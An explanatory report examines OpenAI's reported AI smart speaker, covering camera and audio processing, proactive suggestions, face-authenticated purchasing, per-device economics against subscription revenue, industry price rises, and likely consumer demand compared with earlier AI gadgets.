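Models usually process video as a series of still pictures, called frames. The device periodically selects a frame and compresses it. The software that receives it cuts the frame into small squares and turns those into tokens, which the model processes together with the words of the question. Pydantic, which makes tools for AI developers, gives an example that sends one frame per second alongside the microphone's audio, and says this approximates live video.

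One frame is enough to check on a tray of biscuits. It would be less useful for something quick, such as whether a toddler put a coin in her mouth, because that moment could fall between two frames. The camera must also be pointing the right way, and no report says whether the speaker's moving parts can turn it.

Watching all day would take far more data than listening. If each frame became, say, 250 tokens, a camera taking one frame per second over 16 waking hours would produce 57,600 frames and 14.4 million tokens, about 25 times as many as continuous speech would at the Realtime API's rate. Because processing those tokens costs money, a sensible design would take a picture only when a request seems to need one or when something in the room changes.

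### What can run on the device, and for how long

The speaker can handle beamforming, echo cancellation, wake-word detection and motion detection itself. These jobs run constantly but need little computing, and doing them locally means less sound and fewer pictures leave the house. Phones have recognized faces on the device for years, so matching a face against a few enrolled people is also practical on a small chip.

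The models that handle conversation would almost certainly run in a data center. Uberti and Malkani describe GPT-Live as a service that streams sound to and from OpenAI's servers, and the models behind it are even larger. A small language model could run inside the speaker and set timers when the internet is down, but no report mentions one.

The battery limits how much the speaker can sense. No report gives its capacity, but for illustration, a 10 watt-hour battery, somewhat smaller than a typical phone's, would last 200 hours if waiting for a wake word used 0.05 watts. It would last 5 hours without playing any music if the camera, the processor and a constant Wi-Fi stream together used 2 watts.

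Engineers usually save power by waking the parts in stages. A motion sensor or microphone that uses almost no power stays on, and it switches on the camera or the Wi-Fi only when needed. As a result, the device sometimes misses what happened just before it woke up. The speaker could sense continuously while plugged in, so it may well detect more on its charger than when someone is carrying it.

### When should it speak without being asked?

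Proactive assistance is help that a device offers without being asked, such as the reported example of suggesting an early night before a morning meeting. The device needs information about the person, but choosing when to offer help is harder.

An unprompted suggestion can help or annoy the person who hears it. Let *p* be the chance that the person will welcome it, *b* the benefit if they do, and *c* the annoyance if they don't. Speaking is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). If an unwelcome suggestion is as annoying as a welcome one is helpful, the device should speak when *p* is above 50 percent. If it is three times as annoying, *p* needs to be above 75 percent. The value of *c* also changes with the situation, since a reminder about the bins is much more annoying when the baby has just fallen asleep than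 at breakfast.

Even an accurate device would often interrupt at the wrong time, because moments that merit a suggestion are rare. For example, a speaker might assess 200 moments in a day, of which 5 merit a suggestion. If it spoke up at 80 percent of those 5 and at 2 percent of the other 195, it would make about 4 useful suggestions and 4 unwanted ones.

- Useful suggestions: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- Unwanted interruptions: 195 × 0.02 = 3.9, or about 4

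The device is right about 98 percent of the time, yet half of what it says unprompted is unwelcome. Catching all five good moments in a day would add only one useful suggestion, while cutting the error rate from 2 percent to 1 percent would remove about two unwanted ones. OpenAI would probably do better to make the speaker speak up less often, even if it missed some good moments.

Research on real models points to the same weakness. In *Proactive Agent*, a 2025 paper from the ICLR machine learning conference, Lu and colleagues built a dataset of 6,790 events from people's activity on computers, such as coding and writing. They trained a model to offer help at the right time, and a second model, trained on human annotators' judgments, accepted or rejected each offer. The best version caught every moment when help was due, but only 49.8 percent of its offers were accepted. It was a fairly small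 model and would not be state of the art now, but the test was also easier than an ordinary day at home because moments that called for help were far more common.

In *ContextAgent*, also from 2025, Yang and colleagues came closer to the planned speaker by using video and sound from wearable devices. On a test of 1,000 samples from nine kinds of everyday situation, their system was up to 8.5 percent more accurate than the alternatives at predicting whether someone needed help, a modest gain. Neither study put a talking device in a home for weeks, which is how people would find out whether four interruptions a day are too many.

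OpenAI's developer guides describe an easier kind of unprompted speech. A program can close the voice session while a long task runs, then open a new one to tell the user that the result is ready. The user asked for that result, so *p* is high, and announcing that a flight search is finished is much safer than suggesting that the user go to bed.

A speaker can also lower *c*. It could use the reported lights and moving parts to signal that it has a message, which the owner could ignore or ask to hear. No report describes such a feature, but it would suit Altman's promise of "peace and calm" better than a voice that interrupts dinner.

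### Paying with a face

If OpenAI has kept the face authentication that The Information reported in February, it would probably work roughly like Face ID and similar systems on phones.

To enrol, the owner looks at the camera from several angles, and software turns the images into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. This template is biometric data, which has its own legal rules. When someone later tries to buy something, the device makes a new list from that person's face and calculates how similar it is to the template. If the similarity score is above a threshold, the purchase can go ahead.

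A low threshold causes more false acceptances, in which the wrong person gets through, while a high one causes more false rejections, in which the owner can't buy something because they have just put on glasses, for example. Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, whereas better cameras and software reduce both.

The device must also run a liveness check to confirm that the face is real, since photographs of the owner are easy to find. Face ID does this partly by measuring depth. It projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face and measures how they fall, so a flat picture fails. A system with only an ordinary camera has to look for subtler signs, such as how light falls on skin or how the face moves.

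Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID at less than 1 in 1,000,000, and the phone requires a passcode after five failed attempts. Apple also warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. These exceptions matter a lot for a home speaker because the owner's siblings and children may stand in front of it every day, while a stranger is unlikely to try to order from it.

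Faces are also harder to recognize from a distance. Face ID works best within about half a meter, but a smart speaker may be two meters away across a kitchen. At four times the distance, a face takes up one sixteenth as much of the picture, and one sixteenth as many projected dots land on it. No report mentions a depth sensor, though the "other sensors" in Bloomberg's report could include one.

Google's Pixel 8 phone, from 2023, can approve payments by face using an ordinary front camera. It meets Android's strictest class of biometric check, which allows a false acceptance rate of up to 1 in 50,000, twenty times Apple's figure. That would probably be good enough for buying groceries, provided the owner picks up the speaker and looks into it as they would a phone. Recognizing a buyer from across a dim room is much harder, and Apple's figure is a poor guide to how accurate that would be.

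### Buying something by accident

A face check shows who is in front of the speaker but not whether they meant to buy anything, and most accidental purchases come from mistakes about intent rather than identity.

The best-known case involved Amazon's speakers in January 2017. A six-year-old in Dallas ordered a $170 dollhouse through her family's device. When a television presenter in San Diego repeated her words on air, viewers complained that their own speakers had tried to order dollhouses too. A face check would probably have stopped the girl and the television, though it would not have stopped a parent who looked at the speaker while joking about buying a dollhouse.

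A conversational model makes this kind of mistake more likely in some ways. Older assistants needed something close to a fixed command, whereas GPT-Live can respond to a loosely worded remark. A remark like "We really should get more coffee" could be a request, a complaint or part of an argument. In Agora's test, GPT-Live also replied to voices that weren't addressing it.

The usual safeguard is a separate confirmation, in which the speaker states the item, price and delivery address and waits for a clear yes. Amazon also lets owners require a spoken code or turn off voice purchasing. Other options are a spending limit, a short delay before the order goes through, and approval on a phone, where the buyer can see the item. To pay with an iPhone, Apple requires the owner to double-click a button as well as show their face. The speaker could similarly require a tap on its casing, so that sound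 from a television couldn't complete an order.

In the set-up OpenAI already describes for developers, the surrounding application, rather than the voice model, checks permissions and gets any required confirmation before it acts. This is a sound design because ordinary software can refuse every order that lacks a confirmation, while a language model might occasionally mistake a joke for a yes.

According to the same guide, when a person interrupts GPT-Live, work in the background can continue, and the application determines whether to finish or cancel it. So someone shopping by voice who calls out "no, wait" might silence the speaker without stopping the order. OpenAI would need to make sure those words also stop the order.

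## Can the price pay for the device and the AI behind it?

People buy a smart speaker once, but its maker pays for computing in a data center every time the speaker answers. That expense was tiny when an older assistant set a timer. Fifteen minutes of conversation a day with a large language model could, over a few years, cost the maker more than building the speaker did. OpenAI hasn't said how it would cover that expense.

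### How the price compares

Engadget called the $300 to $400 price range in Bloomberg's August report "ambitiously high." But rival speakers have become more expensive too. Apple raised its prices in June 2026, and Amazon did so without an announcement on August 21, as Herrera reported in *Amazon quietly hiked prices on Echo, Fire TV, Kindle, and eero overnight* (2026).

The table shows US list prices in late August 2026, mostly from PhoneArena's *All of your favorite smart speakers and e-readers just got (way) pricier*. The subscription terms are those Amazon and Google announced in 2025. Amazon was preparing an autumn device event, so its product range may have changed since.

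| Product | Before the summer's increases | Late August 2026 | Subscription for the full AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo Dot | $49.99 | $79.99 | Prime, or $19.99 a month |
| Google Home Speaker | $99.99 | $99.99 | From $10 a month for live chat |
| Amazon Echo Show 5 (display) | $89.99 | $99.99 | Prime, or $19.99 a month |
| Amazon Echo Spot (small display) | $79.99 | $109.99 | Prime, or $19.99 a month |
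| Amazon Echo Dot Max | $99.99 | $119.99 | Prime, or $19.99 a month |
| Apple HomePod mini | $99 | $129 | None |
| Amazon Echo Show 8 (display) | $179.99 | $199.99 | Prime, or $19.99 a month |
| Amazon Echo Studio | $219.99 | $219.99 | Prime, or $19.99 a month |
| Amazon Echo Show 11 (display) | $219.99 | $249.99 | Prime, or $19.99 a month |
| Apple HomePod | $299 | $349 | None |
| Amazon Echo Show 15 (display) | $299.99 | $349.99 | Prime, or $19.99 a month |
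| Amazon Echo Show 21 (display) | $399.99 | $499.99 | Prime, or $19.99 a month |
| OpenAI's speaker, as reported | $200 to $300 (February) | $300 to $400 (August) | Not announced |

The middle of the August range, $350, is a dollar more than a HomePod, about the same as an Echo Show with a 15-inch screen, and three and a half times the price of Google's new speaker. In February, Android Authority doubted that OpenAI would sell its speaker mainly on sound quality, as Apple does. If that doubt is right, people would be paying HomePod prices mostly for the AI.

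A subscription can cost more than the speaker. Google charges extra for Gemini Live, the conversation feature that reviewers of its speaker especially liked, according to Fortune (2026). At $10 a month, three years of it would cost $360, on top of $99.99 for the speaker. Three years of Amazon's AI assistant, Alexa+, would cost someone without Prime about $720. If OpenAI's speaker needed a $20 monthly plan, a $350 device would cost $1,070 over the same period, though it would add only $350 to the spending of someone who already paid for ChatGPT.

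### Three ways to make money from a speaker

A company can earn a margin on the device, which is what is left of the price after paying for parts, assembly, shipping and the retailer's share. Apple largely works this way. Siri needs no subscription, so the price of a HomePod has to cover most of what Apple spends on it. But Apple also offers three free months of Apple Music on its *Buy HomePod* page, presumably hoping that some buyers will keep paying. OpenAI has little experience selling devices beyond its $230 keyboard.

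OpenAI has much more experience with subscriptions. ChatGPT Plus launched at $20 a month in 2023, and Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) lists Pro plans at $100 and $200. A speaker could lead free users to start paying or keep existing subscribers from canceling.

The remaining option is to charge other businesses, through advertising or a share of what people buy. OpenAI has tried both in ChatGPT. In September 2025 it introduced a checkout feature that charged merchants a fee on completed purchases, and in February 2026 it began testing ads for Americans on its free and cheapest paid plans. The speaker's reported face authentication for purchases would fit a plan to earn commissions, but nobody has reported such a plan.

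Advertising is harder without a screen. People can scroll past an ad on a phone, whereas a spoken ad makes them wait.

### What Amazon lost on its devices

Amazon priced its speakers and other devices low, expecting to make money later when their owners shopped more or subscribed to more services. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that the devices business had lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021. That figure covers Kindles and Fire TV as well as Echo speakers.

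The main problem was that people liked their speakers but used them for things that earned Amazon nothing, such as timers, weather forecasts and music. In 2018, The Information reported that only about 2 percent of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year.

Amazon now seems less willing to lose money on each speaker. It charges for Alexa+, although Prime members get it at no extra cost. In September 2025, it launched four Echo models designed for Alexa+, with faster chips and more sensors, according to MacRumors' *Amazon Unveils New Echo Speakers with Alexa+ AI and Omnisense Technology* (2025). The cheapest, the Echo Dot Max, cost twice as much as the ordinary Dot. In August 2026, Amazon raised the price of the ordinary Dot by 60 percent, and a spokeswoman told Herrera that the company had absorbed higher memory costs "for as long as we could." Amazon doesn't publish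 separate results for its devices, so outsiders can't tell whether they now make a profit.

OpenAI would start with one advantage that Amazon lacked in 2017, because it already sells a subscription closely tied to what the speaker does. But it has no store to profit from extra shopping, and its answers need far more computing than Alexa's stock replies did.

### The sum for one speaker

A simple formula shows how these amounts fit together:

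**Lifetime result per device = P − B + 12Tsq − 365Tmc**

P − B is the margin on the hardware. 12Tsq is the average subscription income over the device's life, and 365Tmc is the running cost over the same period. OpenAI has published none of these values for the speaker, so the ones below are illustrative assumptions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| P | Price | $250 or $350 |
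| B | Cost to build and ship | $180 |
| T | Years of use | 3 |
| s | Monthly subscription | $20 |
| q | Share of buyers who subscribe because of the device | To be found |
| m | Minutes of conversation a day | 15 |
| c | Running cost per minute | $0.02 |

At $250, OpenAI would make $70 on the hardware. Three years of conversation would cost it 365 × 3 × 15 × $0.02, or $328.50, leaving a shortfall of $258.50 per device. Each new subscriber would bring in 12 × 3 × $20, or $720, so OpenAI would break even if about 36 percent of buyers became new subscribers ($258.50 ÷ $720). At $350, the shortfall would drop to $158.50 and the break-even share to about 22 percent.

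Those shares are harder to reach than they look because they count only people who pay because of the device. Someone who already pays for ChatGPT brings in no new money by using it through a speaker, unless they would otherwise have canceled. The speaker's first buyers will probably include many of ChatGPT's keenest users, who are the most likely to be subscribers already. The lack of new revenue from them would be partly offset because some of their conversations would move from the phone to the speaker, adding no new expense.

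Frequent use also makes it harder to break even, because the subscription fee is fixed. At 30 minutes a day instead of 15, the break-even share rises to about 82 percent at $250 and 68 percent at $350. Bloomberg's August report, as 9to5Mac relays it, describes a product meant to remain in use throughout the day, so 15 minutes could well be too low.

OpenAI can earn less from a speaker the longer people keep it. Under these assumptions, each speaker costs about $9.10 a month to run. If 22 percent of buyers subscribe, subscriptions bring in an average of only $4.40 a month per speaker, and the shortfall gradually uses up the profit from the original sale. To break even on a $350 speaker that people keep for five years, OpenAI would need about 31 percent of buyers to subscribe.

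The break-even share is less sensitive to the build cost, B. Adding $10 to B raises the share by 1.4 percentage points, and so does taking $10 off the price. A $50 holiday discount would therefore add about 7 points.

In theory, commissions could replace subscriptions. With no new subscribers, OpenAI would need to earn $4.40 a month in some other way from each $350 speaker, or $7.18 from each $250 one. If it kept 2 percent of each purchase, which is also an assumption, the average owner of the $350 speaker would have to buy $220 of goods through it every month. Amazon's experience with voice shopping makes that seem very unlikely.

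### What if a minute costs what OpenAI charges?

The least certain number in the sum is c, the running cost per minute. OpenAI doesn't publish what GPT-Live costs to run, but it does publish what it charges other companies. Its price list, *Flagship models*, gives $0.05 a minute in late November 2026, plus a charge for the second model that handles difficult work. In an illustrative example in OpenAI's guide to voice costs, a 90-second conversation costs 7.5 cents for the voice and 2 cents for the work behind it, or about 6.3 cents a minute.

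A list price normally exceeds the seller's cost, so these figures are better treated as high estimates. The assumed 2 cents is 40 percent of the list price for voice alone.

| Running cost per minute | Over three years | Break-even share at $250 | Break-even share at $350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $164 | 13% | None needed |
| $0.02 (the assumption above) | $329 | 36% | 22% |
| $0.05 (list price, voice only) | $821 | 104%, impossible | 90% |
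| $0.063 (OpenAI's example, with the second model) | $1,040 | 135%, impossible | 121%, impossible |

An outside company paying list prices would lose money on a $250 speaker even if every buyer took out a $20 monthly subscription. OpenAI could break even if its own cost is low enough. That subscription pays for about 33 minutes of conversation a day at 2 cents a minute, but only 13 minutes at 5 cents.

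OpenAI's true cost might be higher than its bills for electricity and chips, and closer to the list price. Computing is scarce, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027, Herrera reports. If OpenAI is also short of capacity, each minute it uses for a speaker costs it the 5 cents a developer would have paid for that minute, even if the servers are cheap to run.

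But AI prices tend to fall. Yotta Labs notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna text models arrived in September at half the price of the ones they replaced. If the speaker's running cost started at 2 cents and halved each year, three years of conversation would cost about $192, and the break-even share would drop to 17 percent at $250 and 3 percent at $350. Even starting from the 5-cent list price, the shares at those prices would be 57 and 43 percent. Voice models may not follow the same path, though, and OpenAI might spend the savings on a better model instead.

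The cost of the AI also depends on how OpenAI handles silence. Developers pay for the whole time a GPT-Live session is open, even when nobody is talking or the microphone is muted. A session left open for 16 waking hours would cost $48 a day at the list price, so the bill would reach the speaker's reported price within a week. The standby mode that OpenAI added in November should reduce this cost, but keeping the session closed until someone says a wake word would reduce it further.

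### Leaving the camera on

The formula covers only conversation. Processing the camera's pictures would take a second model, at additional expense.

OpenAI bills developers for a picture by the number of 32-pixel-wide squares needed to cover it. For most recent models, it multiplies the number of squares by 1.2 to get the number of tokens. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels needs 256 squares (16 × 16), which makes 308 tokens. One of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels makes 1,229 tokens and costs about half a cent at $4 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*.

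GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model on OpenAI's price list, costs $0.10 per million input tokens. The next table assumes that a picture uses as many tokens in Luna as in its predecessor. It keeps voice at 2 cents a minute and prices camera input at the list rate.

| How the speaker uses its camera | Camera cost over three years | Break-even share at $250 | Break-even share at $350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $0 | 36% | 22% |
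| 20 sharp pictures a day, on request | $3 | 36% | 22% |
| One small picture a minute, 16 hours a day | $32 | 40% | 27% |
| One small picture a second, 16 hours a day | $1,943 | 306%, impossible | 292%, impossible |

Having the model look at a jar or a tray of biscuits when someone asks costs almost nothing. Having it watch the room every second would cost more than five times as much as the speaker, even with OpenAI's cheapest model. If OpenAI's true cost were 40 percent of the list price, constant watching would still cost $777, more than a subscriber pays in three years. These figures exclude the cost of any text the model writes about each picture. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, costs 100 times as much as Luna per input token.

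If the speaker observes its users for much of the day, as the February report suggested, it probably has to analyze most of the camera's images itself and send one only when something changes.

### What could have raised the reported price?

The midpoint of the reported price rose by $100 between February and August. No report explains why, and OpenAI's plan may not have changed. Good evidence shows that some costs rose across the industry, but linking them to OpenAI's speaker takes guesswork.

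Memory chips are the best-supported candidate. In a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why It Raised Prices on 14 Products Today* (2026), Apple said AI data centers had created "an extraordinary surge in demand for memory and storage." Amazon gave the same reason two months later. OpenAI's own data centers add to this demand. Micron, which makes memory chips, expects the shortage to last through 2027, so it would still affect a speaker that went on sale that year.

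Still, memory probably can't explain the full $100. Apple raised the HomePod's price by $50, and Amazon raised the prices of its speakers without screens by at most $30. The Next Web's *Amazon raised its device prices by up to 60% overnight* points out that the Echo Studio's price didn't change, and that Amazon hasn't explained why. PhoneArena doubts that a speaker as basic as the Echo Dot contains enough memory to justify a 60 percent increase. Companies may take advantage of a shortage to raise prices they wanted to raise anyway. OpenAI's speaker could need more memory than an Echo, especially if it processes pictures itself, but no report gives its specifications.

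The battery, moving parts and premium metal finish that Bloomberg's sources described all add to the cost of the speaker. A motor is cheap to buy, but the mechanism around it needs assembly and testing, and some units will break under warranty. These features probably make the speaker more expensive than a plastic one that plugs into the wall. The idea that they raised the price after February is conjecture, because OpenAI may have planned them from the start.

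There is even less evidence about tariffs, the taxes a government charges on imports. Neither Apple nor Amazon mentioned them in its statement. The effect on OpenAI would depend on where it has the speaker assembled and the tariff rate in 2027. For illustration, a 10 percent tariff on a speaker imported at a declared value of $180 would add $18 to its cost.

The increase may also have little to do with cost. The design is supposed to set the speaker apart from Apple's and Google's, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026). A company that wants people to see its product as a new kind of computer has a reason not to price it like an Echo. Apple's June increase also made $350 look more ordinary. Bloomberg was still reporting a price of "more than $300" in mid-October, in an article Claims Journal republished as *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely'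 to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

### How much the speaker matters to OpenAI's finances

The break-even calculation leaves out everything OpenAI spends before it sells any speakers. The largest known expense is the $6.5 billion purchase of io. If OpenAI earned $100 on each device, it would have to sell 65 million to recover that amount. Under the original assumptions, OpenAI would earn $100 on a $350 speaker only if 36 percent of buyers subscribed because of the device. The comparison is a little harsh, since OpenAI paid in stock and bought a team that is supposed to produce several devices.

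Salaries add to this. OpenAI reportedly has 200 people working on devices. If each costs $500,000 a year, a plausible guess given the reported stock grants, the team costs $100 million a year. Spread over a million speakers, that adds $100 to the cost of each.

These sums are large for a speaker but small for OpenAI. Claims Journal reported in October that the company is aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion as it prepares to go public, and the price of io is less than half of 1 percent of that. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that its annualized revenue, the current rate of sales extended over a year, had passed $20 billion in 2025. The Information reported that OpenAI used up $2.5 billion in cash in the first half of 2025, on revenue of $4.3 billion. Those figures are old for a company growing so quickly, but they give a sense of scale.

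Five million speakers at $350 would bring in $1.75 billion, less than a tenth of that $20 billion. Running them all would cost about $550 million a year at 2 cents a minute. The speaker may therefore matter more to the share sale as a sign of where OpenAI hopes to grow than for its early profits. Investors would want to know how many buyers subscribe and how much they talk to the speaker, but OpenAI can't measure either until people have it at home.

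OpenAI can also afford to underprice the speaker at first. A loss of $100 on each of a million speakers would total $100 million, which a company of its size could treat as the cost of entering a new market. The same loss on 50 million speakers would total $5 billion, as much as Amazon's devices business reportedly lost in an average year.

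## Would people want it when they already have phones and speakers?

Many Americans already use chatbots or smart speakers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 percent of the 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 used ChatGPT, up from 34 percent a year earlier. In the same survey, 35 percent had a smart speaker, according to Pew Research Center's chart *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker*. But many of these people may not want to spend over $300 on a device that combines two things they already have.

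### What people do with the speakers they have

People mostly use smart speakers to play music, check the weather, ask simple questions and set timers. The table combines two older American surveys. NPR and Edison Research surveyed 800 owners in 2017, according to MarketingProfs. Voicebot, a news site about voice assistants, surveyed 1,000 adults around 2019, according to MediaPost.

| Activity | Owners who do it (2017) | At least monthly (about 2019) | Daily (about 2019) |
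|---|---|---|---|
| Play music | 91% | 70% | 38% |
| Check the weather | 90% | 61% | 36% |
| Ask general questions | 88% | 66% | 37% |

In the 2017 survey, 84 percent also set timers or alarms. Nearly everyone used their speaker for the same few things, but fewer than four in ten used it every day, even for music.

Newer figures from Japan suggest that people still don't talk to their speakers for long. In October 2026, Mai Maruyama of Amazon Japan said that customers there had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years and played more than 520 million hours of music on Echo devices in the past year, according to the Japanese news report *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). She gave the number of customers only as "millions." If that means between two and nine million, the average customer made about 3 to 14 requests a day and played about 10 to 43 minutes of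 music. At a few seconds per request, that is at most a couple of minutes of talking a day, far less than the 15 minutes in the break-even calculation.

Short tasks suit a speaker because people often have their hands full, the request takes a few words, and the response is an action or a single sentence. Mistakes also do little harm, since a wrong song wastes only a few seconds. Because a speaker has no menu, owners have to guess what else it can do, and if every ambitious request fails, they will probably go back to setting timers.

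It is hard to tell from these habits what people would do with a better assistant. They may have stuck to timers because Alexa and Siri did little else well, in which case OpenAI's speaker could change their habits. Or they may not want much more from a smart speaker.

Owners have recently started using their speakers for a slightly wider range of tasks. In a 2026 health survey, 34 percent said they asked their speakers health questions, up from 26 percent in 2024, according to eMarketer's *Smart speakers’ next growth opportunity is health*. Among users aged 65 and over, the share nearly doubled, from 11 to 21 percent. eMarketer doesn't give the sample size. A question about a doctor is also still fairly simple.

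### Have better assistants changed that?

Amazon and Google have been testing this since 2025 by putting large language models into speakers that people already own.

Amazon (2026) reports that "hundreds of millions of customers" use its new Alexa experiences and talk to Alexa "two to three times more." Many of those customers may not be using a speaker. Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store, had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Alexa+ also runs on tablets, in a phone app and on the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). The increase in talking is more interesting, but it starts from a low base. Someone who used to talk to Alexa for two minutes a day would still talk to it for only six if that time tripled.

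Some simple tasks became less reliable with Alexa+. In December 2025, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, wrote that it kept failing to run her coffee machine's routine and gave a different explanation almost every time. The old Alexa's fixed commands were more limited but more predictable.

Google has had more public trouble. *The Google Home Speaker is already experiencing problems* (Morgan, 2026) reported complaints about its new speaker and other devices in early July, soon after the speaker's release. In August, users criticized an update for leaving "missing and broken features" unfixed, according to TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’*.

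Android Authority then asked its readers about Gemini as a replacement for the older Google Assistant. Of the more than 1,300 who voted, 42 percent called Gemini a downgrade and 13 percent an improvement, according to *Survey shows dropping Assistant for Gemini was one of Google's biggest blunders* (Walker, 2026). Another 16 percent thought it was excellent at "AI tasks" but struggled with basic commands. The poll covered phones and cars as well as speakers, and annoyed readers are more likely to vote, so the percentages are a poor guide to what Google's customers as a whole think.

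Opinion began to improve in November. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google made common commands faster and fixed two bugs. Gemini would sometimes lose track of which lights someone had just asked it to turn off, or say that nothing was playing when asked to stop the music. In *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, Steele (2026) found Reddit users who were pleasantly surprised by the speed, though others still complained of mistakes. One of Steele's colleagues agreed that timers and light controls "suddenly feel snappy."

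That praise is for timers and lights, which the old Assistant already handled. People seem to judge a new assistant on the old tasks first, and good conversation doesn't make up for failing to turn off a light. *Poll* (Walker, 2026) reported that Assistant will stop working on Google's home devices on August 2, 2027, which will leave customers no alternative to the new assistant on those devices. OpenAI, by contrast, would have to persuade people to buy its speaker.

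Apple offers less evidence. It postponed its rebuilt Siri in March 2025, and Bloomberg reported that the delay also held up a planned home display. In January 2026, Apple announced that it would base its models on Google's Gemini. It doesn't publish sales figures for the HomePod. In a 2024 Statista survey, 16 percent of American speaker owners had a HomePod, 60 percent had an Amazon Echo and 23 percent had a Google Home, according to Voronoi's *Alexa, What's America's Favorite Smart Speaker?* (2025).

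### The Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1

Two start-ups have already tried to sell new devices built around an AI assistant, and both did badly.

In April 2024, Humane began shipping the AI Pin, a $699 computer that clipped to a shirt and needed a $24 monthly subscription. It had a camera, a microphone and a small laser that projected text onto the wearer's palm. Humane presented it as a way to get things done without taking out a phone. Two former Apple employees founded the company, and Altman was an investor.

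Reviewers found that the Pin was slow, ran hot, needed frequent battery changes and often gave wrong answers. David Pierce of The Verge scored it 4 out of 10 and wrote that the only thing he could rely on it to do was tell the time. Marques Brownlee, a popular YouTube reviewer, called it the worst product he had ever reviewed. The Verge later reported that customers returned more Pins than they bought between May and August 2024, and that only about 7,000 remained with customers.

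In February 2025, the computer maker HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in. Humane shut down the Pin's servers ten days after the announcement. The Pin could still report its battery level after that, but it could no longer make calls or answer questions.

The Rabbit R1, a handheld device with a small screen, cost $199 and needed no subscription. Jesse Lyu, Rabbit's founder, promised a "large action model" that would operate apps for the owner. When the R1 shipped in spring 2024, it worked with only Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney. Reviewers found those connections unreliable and the battery poor, and Pierce gave it 3 out of 10. Android Authority ran the R1's software on an ordinary phone, showing that it was essentially an Android app.

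Rabbit sold about 100,000 devices, but Lyu put active users at only around 5,000 in September 2024. The company outlasted Humane and released a rebuilt operating system for the R1 a year later.

Ive called both devices "very poor products" in a May 2025 Bloomberg interview. He was promoting a rival, but most reviewers agreed with him. Some of the reasons the devices were poor would also apply to a home speaker.

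| What went wrong | Would it affect OpenAI's speaker? |
|---|---|
| Heat and short battery life | Hardly at all when plugged in. It could when someone carries the speaker around with the camera on. |
| Slow replies | Much less. In Agora's test, GPT-Live typically began its reply after about 1.1 seconds. |
| Wrong answers | Yes. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a spoken answer is harder to check than one on a screen. |
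| Few working services | Yes, unless OpenAI arranges good connections to music, shops and appliances before launch. |
| A phone could do the same job | Partly. A phone is less convenient when someone is cooking or has left it in another room. |
| Awkward to wear or use in public | No, because the speaker would stay at home. |
| Useless without the maker's servers | Yes. OpenAI is much richer than Humane, but it could still discontinue a product that sells badly. |

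The speaker would therefore avoid most of the physical problems, some of them because it would be plugged in. Its overlap with phones is harder to solve with engineering. Many people tried the R1 because its price was low, but most stopped using it once the novelty wore off. OpenAI's speaker would cost more than the R1, and people would need to use it for years to justify a subscription.

### Why camera glasses sold

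Camera glasses did much better. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban glasses with Meta, reported in February 2026 that it had sold more than 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, compared with about 2 million in the previous two years combined.

The glasses have a camera, microphones, small speakers and an AI assistant, much like the Pin. But someone who never talks to the assistant still has a pair of sunglasses that take photographs and play music. The glasses also connect to the internet through the owner's phone and aren't meant to replace the phone. So their sales show that many people will buy a camera with an assistant attached, but not that they buy it for the assistant.

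The equivalent for OpenAI's speaker is playing music, the main thing people already use speakers for. A device the size of a hockey puck has room for only a small driver, the part that moves air to make sound, so it will struggle to produce deep bass. If the device disappoints its owners, they might be left with a mediocre loudspeaker, whereas disappointed HomePod owners still have a good one.

### Would a phone or earbuds be enough?

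Anyone with a phone can already talk to ChatGPT, show it something through the camera and carry it into the kitchen. Lovejoy (2026), in *OpenAI's hardware device may compete with AirPods Ultra*, argues that OpenAI's product could partly compete with Apple's planned earbuds, and that the earbuds could easily be more popular. The earbuds would go wherever their owner goes, whereas even a portable speaker mostly stays at home.

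The best argument that they would comes from Gianmaria Visconti, a regional manager for Alexa at Amazon, though he was selling Amazon's own speakers. At the launch in Japan, he said that most AI products are for individuals, who have to take out a phone, tap the screen and open an app. That doesn't suit everyone in a household. A child could ask a speaker for help with homework, and an elderly person could use one to keep track of medicine, without needing a phone.

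This is a good argument for a speaker in a shared room, but some of the reported plans for OpenAI's device weaken it. A speaker that draws on one person's emails is less suitable for a whole family. While helping a child with homework, it might read out a parent's message from the bank. The device would need to recognize who is speaking and keep each person's information separate.

In *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater*, Wallace (2026) concluded in July that the device sounded less like an "iPhone killer." That is a sensible way to judge it, because people can find a speaker useful without giving up their phones, but they need a reason to prefer it to a cheaper Echo.

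### How far would ChatGPT's popularity carry it?

Roughly 117 million American adults, or 44 percent, use ChatGPT, a bigger potential market than Humane or Rabbit ever had. For OpenAI to sell 5 million speakers, only about 4 percent of these users would need to buy one, even with no buyers abroad.

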